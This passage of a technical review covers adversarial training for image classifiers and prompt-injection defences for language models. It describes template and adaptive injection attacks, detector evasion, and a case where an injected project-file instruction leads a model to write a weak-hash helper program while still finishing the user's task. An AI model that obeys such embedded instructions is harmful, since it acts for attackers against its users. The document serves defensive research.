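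The result depended on giving the attacked images extra weight. With 10 of the 100 classes attacked and every image weighted equally, robust accuracy on the new task was 8%. It rose to 30% when the weight on each attacked image, $w_A$, was raised to 9, so that the attacked and unattacked images counted equally in total. The best transfer in this case came with a $w_A$ of 18. The heavy weighting lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the unattacked CIFAR-100 classes, so it only makes sense when the developer plans to discard the original classifier.

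### What attacking fewer images saves

In these experiments, the network was never trained on an attacked version of any image in part B. This reduced the adversarial data needed, because fewer distinct images had to be attacked. Most other proposals choose a new subset at every step or every few passes, which saves computation but not data. If a developer attacks a random quarter of the images on each pass, the chance that a given image is never attacked in 20 passes is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so all but about 160 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images will have been attacked at least once. Good results from such a method are no evidence that a network can resist attacks on images like those it trained on only in unattacked form.

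The saving in computation is easy to estimate. With a 10-step attack, an attacked image costs 11 gradient computations and an untouched one costs 1. If the developer attacks a share $\rho$ of the images, the average is

$$11\rho + (1-\rho) = 1 + 10\rho$$

Attacking a quarter of the images takes 3.5 gradient computations per image, 68% less than attacking all of them. Attacking half takes 6, which is 45% less. The saving is smaller when the attack itself takes less computation. With a one-step attack, attacking a quarter of the images lowers the number of gradient computations per image from 2 to 1.25, a 37.5% reduction. These figures exclude the computation needed to choose the images. Ranking them by entropy, for instance, requires training an ordinary network first.

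The same ratio of clean to adversarial images can require different amounts of computation. "One to one" may mean that every image appears twice, once clean and once attacked, as in the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. With a 10-step attack, that takes 12 gradient computations per image, more than standard adversarial training. "One to one" may also mean that the developer attacks half the images and leaves the rest clean, which takes an average of 6 per image.

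### Attacking a different subset at each step

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch. They favour images with a small margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. An image's chance of selection is roughly inversely proportional to the absolute size of its margin, so images near the boundary between two classes come up most often. They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with 40-step PGD:

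| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All images attacked | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Quarter attacked, chosen by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| Quarter attacked, chosen at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |

There are several reasons to doubt the paper's finding that attacking a well-chosen quarter of the images works better than attacking all of them. The paper names AutoAttack as one of its tests but gives only PGD results. Its network trained with every image attacked is a weak baseline, since Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under 20-step PGD years earlier, though with a larger network. Attacking fewer images usually raises clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues, but attacking a random quarter lowered it by more than 7 points here, which suggests that something else was wrong with that run.

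A 2-point lead over full adversarial training is also small for this field. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note that most proposed improvements to adversarial training help less than stopping training early.

Training time fell by less than the number of gradient computations would predict. Ye and colleagues also compute a clean loss on the whole batch, including the attacked images, which brings the total to 3.75 gradient computations per image. That should take 66% less time than full adversarial training. Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a reduction of 22%, although they describe it as nearly a twofold speed-up. Selecting images and loading data also take time, so a developer should time a short run before relying on the predicted reduction.

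Researchers are still working on selection rules of this kind. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) scores each image in a batch by how unstable the network is around it, then attacks only the highest-scoring images.

*Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (Gupta and Narayan, 2023) describes an earlier method with a cruder filter. The method adds random pixel changes of up to 60 levels and a few random grid lines to each training image. If these change the network's answer, the image joins an "adversarially-prone subset", which contains about 30–40% of the data and is updated every four passes. Every third training step attacks images from this subset, and the other two train normally. On CIFAR-10, with FGSM at 4/255, this reduced training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours and robust accuracy from 86.10% to 85.46%.

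The loss looks negligible, but the paper reports no test with PGD or AutoAttack, and 86% is suspiciously high. At the same epsilon, a similar network that other researchers trained with PGD scored about 72% under a much stronger attack. The experiment shows that the shortcut preserves the benefit of FGSM training, but that benefit may be little more than resistance to FGSM itself.

### Leaving images out altogether

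Data pruning removes the unselected images from training altogether. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed CIFAR-10 images once, early in training, and then continued training on the rest with a one-step attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.59% with all the images, 39.63% with a random 20% removed, and 33.54% with a random 60% removed. Removing 60% cut training time by 47%. Each accuracy figure is an average over 30 networks, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses.

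Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, choose the images more carefully. One of their methods looks for a subset whose combined effect on the network's parameters is close to that of the full dataset, and repeats the search every 20 passes. They used it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. Keeping 30% of CIFAR-10 made training three times as fast, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.06% to 42.19% and clean accuracy from 82.73% to 75.67%. They claim in the abstract that robustness is "similar or superior" to training on everything, which these figures contradict.

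The same experiments included Bullet-Train, an older method that keeps every image but uses less computation to attack some of them. It was 2.16 times as fast as full training and scored 47.93% under AutoAttack, a drop of 1.1 points. With a different training loss, called MART, the drop was 3.2 points, about half the drop from pruning.

Pruning the dataset saves very little more computation than keeping every image and attacking only some, and it loses a lot of variety. With a 10-step attack, keeping 30% of the images and attacking them all takes 3.3 gradient computations per image of the original dataset. Training on the other 70% as well, without attacking them, raises this to 4.0. It also keeps the variety of the full dataset, which matters because robust training is usually short of distinct images already.

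### Hardest first, or hardest left out?

Some methods attack the hardest images first because a network is already sure about the easy ones and should learn little from attacks on them. Experiments by Losch and colleagues partly support this. Attacking the easiest images first gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the hardest first, but attacking random images did about as well as attacking the hardest, on every dataset and at every subset size. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images matters more than how close each image is to a decision boundary.

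Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the hardest training images reduce adversarial robustness. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and tested them with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack designed for evaluation. Removing the 10,000 hardest images late in training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

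Their explanation starts with a linear classifier. How much an example changes the weights during training depends on $1-\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the example's score for the correct class and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. For an easy example with a score of 5, this value is about 0.01, and an attack that lowers the score by 1 raises it only to 0.02. The same attack on a hard example with a score of 0.5 raises the value from 0.38 to 0.62. Attacks therefore increase the influence of hard examples far more than that of easy ones.

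Lee and colleagues found that networks mostly memorised the hard images instead of learning something general from them. A network could reach up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if they were in its training set, but it scored 0% on them if they were left out. By contrast, a network did fairly well on easy images even when it hadn't trained on them. Networks trained only on the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.68%, worse than guessing among ten classes, compared with 39.56% for the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training on the same two sets gave almost identical clean accuracies, 77.60% and 78.46%. The hard images therefore contain enough information to classify clean images, but apparently not the kind needed to classify attacked ones.

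These findings conflict less with those of Losch and colleagues than they seem to, because the two groups treated unselected images differently. Losch and colleagues kept the easy images in training without attacking them, so a network that trained on attacked hard images still learned from typical ones. Lee and colleagues removed the unselected images entirely. When unselected images are removed, the harm comes from losing the easy ones, as Kaufmann and colleagues also found with their pruned networks.

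"Hard" also has different meanings. Lee and colleagues count how often the network misclassifies an image during training, which ranks mislabelled and atypical pictures as the hardest. Entropy measures how unsure the network is. If a clear picture of a dog is labelled as a cat, the network may confidently answer "dog", giving the picture low entropy but a high error count. The margin rule of Ye and colleagues would also tend to skip this picture, because its margin is large, though negative. Two researchers can therefore both recommend attacking or dropping "the hardest images" but mean different pictures.

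Timing and attack size probably explain some of the remaining difference. The harm Lee and colleagues describe appears mainly late in training, as part of robust overfitting, and Losch and colleagues avoided much of that phase by using early stopping. The harm also grows with epsilon. At 2/255, removing the hardest 10% of images slightly lowered robust accuracy instead of raising it. When Losch and colleagues used the same 8/255 limit as Lee and colleagues, attacking only the hardest images led to the collapse to 0%. Neither group ran both designs in a single set-up, so this explanation is an inference.

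Removing hard images is also difficult to get right. On CIFAR-10, removing up to about 20% of the data helped, but removing more began to hurt, and the turning point changed with epsilon. Lee and colleagues prefer to keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones. Softening gives the labelled class less than 100% of the training target and divides the rest among the other classes, with more softening for harder images. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Softening all labels equally gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%.

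A developer who can attack only some of the training images should start by choosing them at random and leaving the rest unattacked. Random selection doesn't require scoring the images, and it avoided the collapse at 8/255. A more complex selection rule is worth adopting only if it beats random selection under a strong attack when both networks are trained equally well.

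## Building a dataset that covers many kinds of attack

After choosing which inputs to attack, a developer must choose which attacks to use. Producing more examples of a known attack only takes more computation, but covering an attack that nobody has described yet is much harder, and attackers choose their attacks after training has finished. Suppose a model blocks nine kinds of attack completely and has no defence against a tenth. An attacker who picks one kind at random succeeds 10% of the time, while one who tries all ten always succeeds. Doubling the number of training examples for the first nine would not change either success rate.

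### Why one limit on image changes doesn't cover another

For images, geometry explains much of the problem. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much, the image moves a Euclidean distance of $0.031 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74, which exceeds an L2 limit of 0.5. But the L2 limit allows the attacker to change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times as much as the L-infinity limit permits. Each limit allows images that the other rules out. An L-infinity limit would have to be 0.5 to cover both, and that would let an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey.

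The two kinds of robustness can also require different classifiers. A third measure, the L1 distance, adds up the absolute changes to all the values. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, the largest possible shift in the score under each limit is:

$$L_\infty:\ \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad L_2:\ \epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \qquad L_1:\ \epsilon \max_i |w_i|$$

Relying on a few strong input values helps against L-infinity attacks because it keeps the sum of the weights small. Spreading the weight over many values is better against L1 attacks because then no single weight is large.

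Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both kinds of attack. In their artificial data, each example has one strong value, +1 or −1, that usually matches the class. It also has many weak values, each shifted towards the class by much less than the noise in it. With 10,000 of them, a shift of 0.02 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, adding up the weak values gives the right class about 98% of the time.

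An L-infinity attack with an epsilon of 0.04 reverses the lean of every faint value and can leave the strong value unchanged. An L1 attack with a total budget of 2 reverses only the strong value. After the L1 attack, an input from class +1 usually has a strong value of −1 and faint values that lean positive. An input from class −1 looks exactly the same after the L-infinity attack. Any label a classifier gives is wrong for one of the two, so its error rate averaged over both attacks is at least 50%.

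The trade-off needn't be this extreme for photographs, but Tramèr and Boneh found a similar one in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No network they trained against several attacks was as robust as networks trained against each attack separately. They tried training on every attacked version of an image and training only on the version with the highest loss. With three 10-step attacks, the second option takes about 31 gradient computations per image, compared with 11 for one attack.

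Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the limits within a single attack. At each step, their attack tries a move under each limit and keeps the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, this gave a robust accuracy of 47.0% against an attacker who could use any of the three limits, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. (Briefly fine-tuning a network that already resists one norm is a cheaper way to cover several.)

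Covering three norms still leaves out attacks that no norm describes well. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Training against one type didn't always protect against another, and sometimes made the network more vulnerable. The same researchers then designed four new attacks for *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), including one that adds computed fog and one that adds snow. Existing defences gave little protection against attacks they hadn't been trained on.

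One response is to define the limit more broadly instead of listing more attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited how different an altered image would look to a person, which they estimated from a neural network's internal features. They tested the trained network against an attacker who could choose among five attacks not used in training. Its accuracy was more than double that of the next best network. The approach depends on a good measure of visual similarity, and text has no comparable measure that would cover most attacks.

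### People as a source of attacks

Developers can ask people to find inputs that a language model handles badly, which is known as red-teaming. People can come up with strategies that no existing program uses. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried red-teaming in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, using a classifier that screened continuations of short stories and was supposed to reject any in which someone was injured. Contractors wrote continuations containing injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on these examples. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

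Adversarial training doubled the average time it took to find a new failure with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The classifier did no worse on ordinary stories.

The tool still gave the attackers a large advantage. With it, they beat the trained classifier in 26 minutes, only 6 minutes longer than unaided attackers had needed to beat the original. A better attack tool could therefore cancel much of the gain from adversarial training. The tests also used the same kinds of attack as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the classifier would resist a new strategy.

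Human data also takes more work to collect as the defence improves. At 26 minutes each, 1,000 new failures would take more than 430 hours. People are unlikely to think of the odd strings of tokens that a program such as GCG finds, so even a large human dataset leaves out some attacks.

### Templates produce volume without much variety

The source of the data matters a lot in defending against prompt injection. Most trained defences require the application to mark the user's instruction as trusted and material that may contain an injection, such as an email, as untrusted.

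The easiest training examples to make come from templates, such as a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, followed by a new task. Meta-SecAlign, a leading defence from 2025, takes an ordinary instruction and its data, then adds an instruction from an unrelated example to the beginning or end of the data. The model learns to prefer the response to the original instruction over the response to the added one. A developer can make thousands of these examples without searching for an attack.

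*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with and without the Meta-SecAlign defence. Fixed templates succeeded in 98.1% of tests against the undefended model and 1.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence, succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign version in 89.1% of tests when the attacker could try up to 800 injections per test, improving them in response to the model's answers. Testing only with templates would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

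Detectors, which flag suspicious text before the main model acts on it, can fail in the same way. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector made by Meta, and it missed 59% of the attacks in an existing dataset. A fine-tuned version missed none and raised no false alarms. But when they changed the content of the attacks and kept the structure of the tasks, the fine-tuned detector missed 85 out of 100. They don't report how the original detector did on the altered attacks, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning made it worse at recognising them.

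Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, to detect attacks. Its F1 score on known attacks was 0.985. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and the maximum is 1.) They say the detector's performance fell significantly on new styles of injection but give no figure.

Even training against an active attacker doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many kinds of attack. DataSentinel's developers trained it against attacks optimised to evade it. Wang and colleagues found that it missed none of the attacks in its own benchmark but 67% of those in theirs, which adds techniques such as splitting an instruction into pieces, hiding it in structured data, or pleading with the model. They built that benchmark alongside a rival detector, so an independent test would be more convincing. DataSentinel also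 missed 49% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers created.

Their own detector, PromptSleuth, asks a language model to summarise the tasks in a prompt and flags any task unrelated to what the application is meant to do. This works however the attacker phrases the injection, but it has trouble when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. For example, if a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest hotel, an injected request to book the most expensive one looks related because it is also a hotel booking.

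### Injections whose answers are almost right

Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LOCALALIGN*, build training data around cases like the hotel booking. They argue that Meta-SecAlign's examples are too easy because the correct response and the one the injection asks for usually have nothing in common. In one example, the user asks whether it is true or false that a forecast is sunny, and the correct answer is "True". The injected instruction is a multiplication problem whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject "98" without learning to resist an injection that would lead it to answer "False".

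LocalAlign begins with a round of Meta-SecAlign training. The partly trained model then writes a new injected instruction for each example. The instruction must involve the same broad type of task and use the same data, but require a meaningfully different answer. For the forecast, it might be to say whether rain is likely, which gives "False". Training then focuses more on examples where the model still assigns the wrong answer almost as much probability as the right one.

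Writing each instruction takes one query to the model, so the method needs little compute. Gong and colleagues estimate that finding the training injections with GCG would take 31,928 GPU-hours, more than 6,000 times as many as their standard fine-tuning, which takes about 5 (two GPUs for two and a half hours).

They tested the method on datasets and attack goals that were absent from training. These are some of the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

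| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (questions about scientific papers), template attacks | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| Qasper, adaptive attacks | 87.0% | 56.0% | 9.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several passages), template attacks | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive attacks | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% |
| InjecAgent (a model that uses tools), template attacks | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

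The adaptive attacks in the table also use templates, but they imitate the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Gong and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA remains difficult because an injection in one passage can become mixed with the evidence the model needs.

The new examples account for much of the improvement. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with Meta-SecAlign's examples and kept the rest of the method, template attacks succeeded in 27.0% of Qasper tests instead of 7.0%, and in 21.5% of InjecAgent tests instead of none. This is better evidence than the correlation they use to motivate the method. The Meta-SecAlign model was more likely to give an attacker's answer when that answer was close to the right one, but the correlation was only −0.22, so closeness explained about 5% of the variation.

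A stronger attacker still succeeded fairly often. PISmith trains a separate language model to write injections and rewards it when the defended model follows them. Averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper, its attacks succeeded in 65.0% of tests against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% against LocalAlign.

Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 80.3% undefended to 73.9% with the defence, so Gong and colleagues are too generous in describing the two models' general ability as comparable. Most of the drop also appeared with Meta-SecAlign alone, which scored 75.2%.

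### Searching for attacks on the current model

LocalAlign makes the attacker's goal harder to reject but doesn't search for the most effective wording. Chen and colleagues do search, and avoid the cost of GCG by having a language model rewrite the injections in ordinary language. They begin with 19,157 template examples and process them in batches:

1. An attacking model proposes eight rewrites of each injection.
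2. The model in training, in its latest version, responds to all of them.
3. A judging model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and explains how the attack could improve.
4. The highest-scoring rewrite goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, the developer trains on the best injection found.

Each example therefore goes through 240 attempts, or about 4.6 million for the whole dataset. The dataset still has only 19,157 examples, but each contains an injection that the search selected for its effect on the model. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. According to the injection, a final validation step requires the model to make an anagram of "fire".

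The run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings, which takes less compute and has been used by other researchers against jailbreaks, but they didn't find it effective for prompt injection.

They also changed the training loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another while measuring its progress from a reference model. Both losses have the form

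$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid z)}\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection, $y_w$ is the response to the user, and $y_l$ is the response to the attacker. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original, undefended model assign to a response. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. In DPO, $z$ is $x_{\text{inj}}$, while in SecPO it is the same input without the injection, so its reference is how the original model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

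Suppose the original model gives the attacker's response a log-probability 50 units higher than the user's response when the injection is present, and 50 units lower when it is absent. Training has so far made the two responses equally likely under the new model when the injection is present. Under DPO, the expression in brackets is +5, because the new model is already much better than a poor reference. Further training then has little effect on this example. Under SecPO, the expression is −5, and the push towards the user's response is about 150 times as strong. SecPO therefore continues to correct the model on the examples where the injection had the greatest effect.

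### How well the searched injections worked

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B while searching for attacks against it. They then reused the finished dataset to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, without generating any new attacks. The table gives the success rates of three attacks that they didn't use in training:

| Model and test attack | Templates, DPO loss | Searched injections, DPO loss | Searched injections, SecPO loss |
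|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Genetic and TAP could try up to 800 injections in each test, and PISmith could try 10. The model failed the test if even one injection succeeded.

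Better data helped in every row, but with better data alone, the Genetic attack still succeeded against Qwen 60.9% of the time. The new loss reduced that to 13.3%. The results for the two models may differ partly because the search had targeted Llama's weaknesses, although the models also differ in size and design.

The fixed file of attacks worked even though adversarial images prepared from a starting model quickly lose their value. The injections in this file came from searches against successively more robust versions of Llama, so many of them had already beaten a partly defended model. They're also ordinary sentences that can work on other language models in the same way.

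The dataset also helped with a different training method, SecOPD. Chen and colleagues applied SecOPD to Qwen twice, changing only the injections in the training data. The new injections reduced the success rate of Genetic from 86.7% to 34.4%. On DTaP, a benchmark of realistic tasks for AI agents, the rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

These tests vary in how much they differ from the training. Genetic and TAP resemble the search used to make the training data, because they also use a language model to rewrite injections in response to feedback. PISmith is less similar because it trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. The least similar attacks Chen and colleagues tested write instructions on an image and revise them over up to 1,600 attempts. The training data contained no images, but none of these attacks succeeded against the SecPO version of Qwen, whereas 77–100% succeeded against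 Meta-SecAlign.

The protection also extended to agents that carry out tasks in several steps, which were absent from training too. On AgentDojo, the Genetic attack succeeded in 78.8% of tests against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Training barely changed Qwen's average score on six tests of ordinary ability, which went from 88.9% to 89.1%.

The results for SecPO and LocalAlign aren't directly comparable because the two papers' tests differ in difficulty. PISmith succeeded against Meta-SecAlign versions of Llama in 95.1% of tests in one paper and 65.0% in the other. Chen and colleagues also switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning during training and testing, so their results don't show how well SecPO would protect a model that uses it.

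### Attacks that still succeed

140 of the 1,838 injections in DTaP still worked against the SecPO version of Qwen. Many presented the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the model to repair a Python environment. The attacker had written in a project file that the tests would pass only if the model also created and ran a helper program that used MD5, a weak hash function. The model repaired the environment and wrote the program.

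In 75 of the 140 successful attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice anything wrong. These injections are hard to train against because project files often contain real requirements, so a model that ignored every instruction in them would be less useful. But if the model follows the instructions that seem relevant, it can be deceived.

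An attacker may not need to give the model an instruction. Gong and colleagues tested attacks that plant false information in the material that a model reads. Training a model to ignore hidden commands gave it little protection against these attacks, which succeeded 60.0% of the time against the undefended model, 57.6% against Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% against LocalAlign.

The attacks that still succeed may at least cost more. Chen and colleagues found that the average cost of a successful Genetic attack on AgentDojo rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The $34.90 average comes from only seven successes, and $35 wouldn't deter someone who expected to steal much more.

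### Developers who keep renewing their data

Attackers can respond to each new defence, so some developers keep collecting attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses the results to make the model more resistant.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for an agent that browses the web for users. According to ITPro, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker. When the attacker finds a possible new technique, OpenAI trains updated agents against it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. TechInformed reports that OpenAI released one such update after the attacker found a new class of injections. OpenAI doesn't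 expect the process to end, and told users that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

A loop like this broadens the dataset only if the attacker keeps finding different kinds of attack. In an earlier post, OpenAI noted that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. An attacker rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second method. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by also rewarding attacks that differ from earlier attempts. Its attacks were considerably more diverse than those from previous methods and remained highly effective.

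The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its more recent attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defending models, on a broad set of scenarios. The tests included fraudulent payment instructions, theft of passwords and other credentials, and attempts to switch off two-factor authentication. Training against several defenders should make it harder for GPT-Red to succeed by exploiting one model's peculiarities. OpenAI says the training used as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

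OpenAI now uses GPT-Red in training its production models. It reports that in its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. This ratio doesn't show how many attacks still succeed, because a fall from 60% to 10% would give the same ratio as a fall from 0.6% to 0.1%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new adversarial data, because other parts of the training may have changed between the two releases.

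## Adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary image model

Many developers already have an accurate image classifier and would rather make it robust than train a new one. If the task stays the same, 10 to 20 passes of adversarial training can make the classifier at least as robust as a full run of plain PGD training would, though less robust than the best full-length methods. If the classifier also has to learn a new task during this phase, full-strength attacks can stop it from learning much, so the developer has to introduce them gradually.

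### Ten passes with a rising and falling learning rate

Jeddi and colleagues published a simple recipe for adversarial fine-tuning in 2020. The developer first trains a network in the ordinary way or downloads one. Jeddi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes, and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a publicly available ResNet-50. The developer then trains the network on PGD examples for only 10 passes. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters, starts low, rises for the first few of these passes and then falls quickly.

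Starting with a low learning rate protects clean accuracy, because attacked images are new to an ordinary network and large updates on new data can erase what it learned from the old. Once the network has begun to adjust, a higher rate lets it adapt faster. Lowering the rate quickly afterwards guards against robust overfitting. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned the same small network with six schedules that differed only in how long the learning rate stayed at each level before halving. When the rate stayed at each level longer, robust accuracy rose on the training images but fell on the test images, and clean test accuracy also fell.

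These are their main results, with an epsilon of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full PGD training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 90 hours |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-100, full PGD training | 62% | 20.50% | about 83 hours |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 8 hours |
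| ImageNet, full PGD training | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

Fine-tuning gave higher clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher and its robust accuracy 2 points lower, and it took about a ninth of the time.

A better starting network improved the results further. When Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 extra images to the ordinary training phase on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. On ImageNet, they tried a ResNet-50 whose developers had trained it using around a billion images. After the same 32 hours of fine-tuning, its clean accuracy was 74.5% and its robust accuracy was 50.5%, 7.5 points higher than the standard ResNet-50's robust accuracy. In both cases, the fine-tuning used only the original training images, so it didn't require adversarial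 versions of the extra ones.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The CIFAR-10 networks had different designs, and the fully trained one was slightly deeper. This should have helped it, since larger networks are usually more robust. On CIFAR-100, where both networks in the table have the same design, fine-tuning still led by 2.8 points. However, Free AT, a variant of adversarial training that needs less compute, beat fine-tuning there, reaching 25.88% with a deeper network.

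The age of the CIFAR-10 baseline is a bigger problem. Its scores match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and researchers have since made full adversarial training much more effective. Pang and colleagues reached 54.39% with TRADES under AutoAttack, a harder test than 20-step PGD, after changing only the weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameters. Their network was also twice as wide, however. A baseline that had overfitted or used poor settings could account for much of fine-tuning's 6-point lead on CIFAR-10.

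The reported times also leave out the ordinary training phase. The 486 minutes listed for fine-tuning can't include it, because ordinary training of the same design took about 750 minutes. Both phases together take about 1,240 minutes, compared with 5,418 for full PGD training. That makes the method about 4.4 times as fast, instead of the 11 times that applies if a developer already has the ordinary model.

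Fine-tuning may not be the fastest option for a developer who doesn't already have an ordinary trained model. The same results include ATTA, which trains from scratch but reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes. It used a somewhat larger network and scored 50.96% in 134 minutes, less than a percentage point below fine-tuning.

### Results under AutoAttack

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, provide a better test. They trained networks normally on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, fine-tuned them with 10-step PGD for 20, and compared them with fully trained networks of the same design. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at 8/255:

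| Network | Full PGD training: clean | Full PGD training: robust | Fine-tuning: clean | Fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.71% | 44.19% | 84.08% | 45.36% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 87.54% | 48.74% |

So fine-tuning still beats full training under a stronger attack and with a matched design, though only by about 1 point for the ResNet-18. Its 4.7-point lead for the much larger WideResNet should be treated with some caution. Full training made that network no more robust than the ResNet-18, when a network of that size should have done better, which again suggests an overfitted or poorly tuned baseline. Plain fine-tuning did not match four more advanced full-length methods in the same paper, which scored between 52% and 54% with clean accuracies of 86% to 88%.

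Adversarial fine-tuning still saves a lot of computation. With 10-step PGD, 100 ordinary passes followed by 20 adversarial ones take 320 gradient computations per image, compared with 1,320 if all 120 passes are adversarial.

Suzuki and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changes a network's internal features. They compared the features that two networks computed for the same clean image, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The similarity to an ordinary network was 0.255 for a fully adversarially trained network and 0.753 for a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned network had therefore become robust while keeping much of what it had learned in ordinary training.

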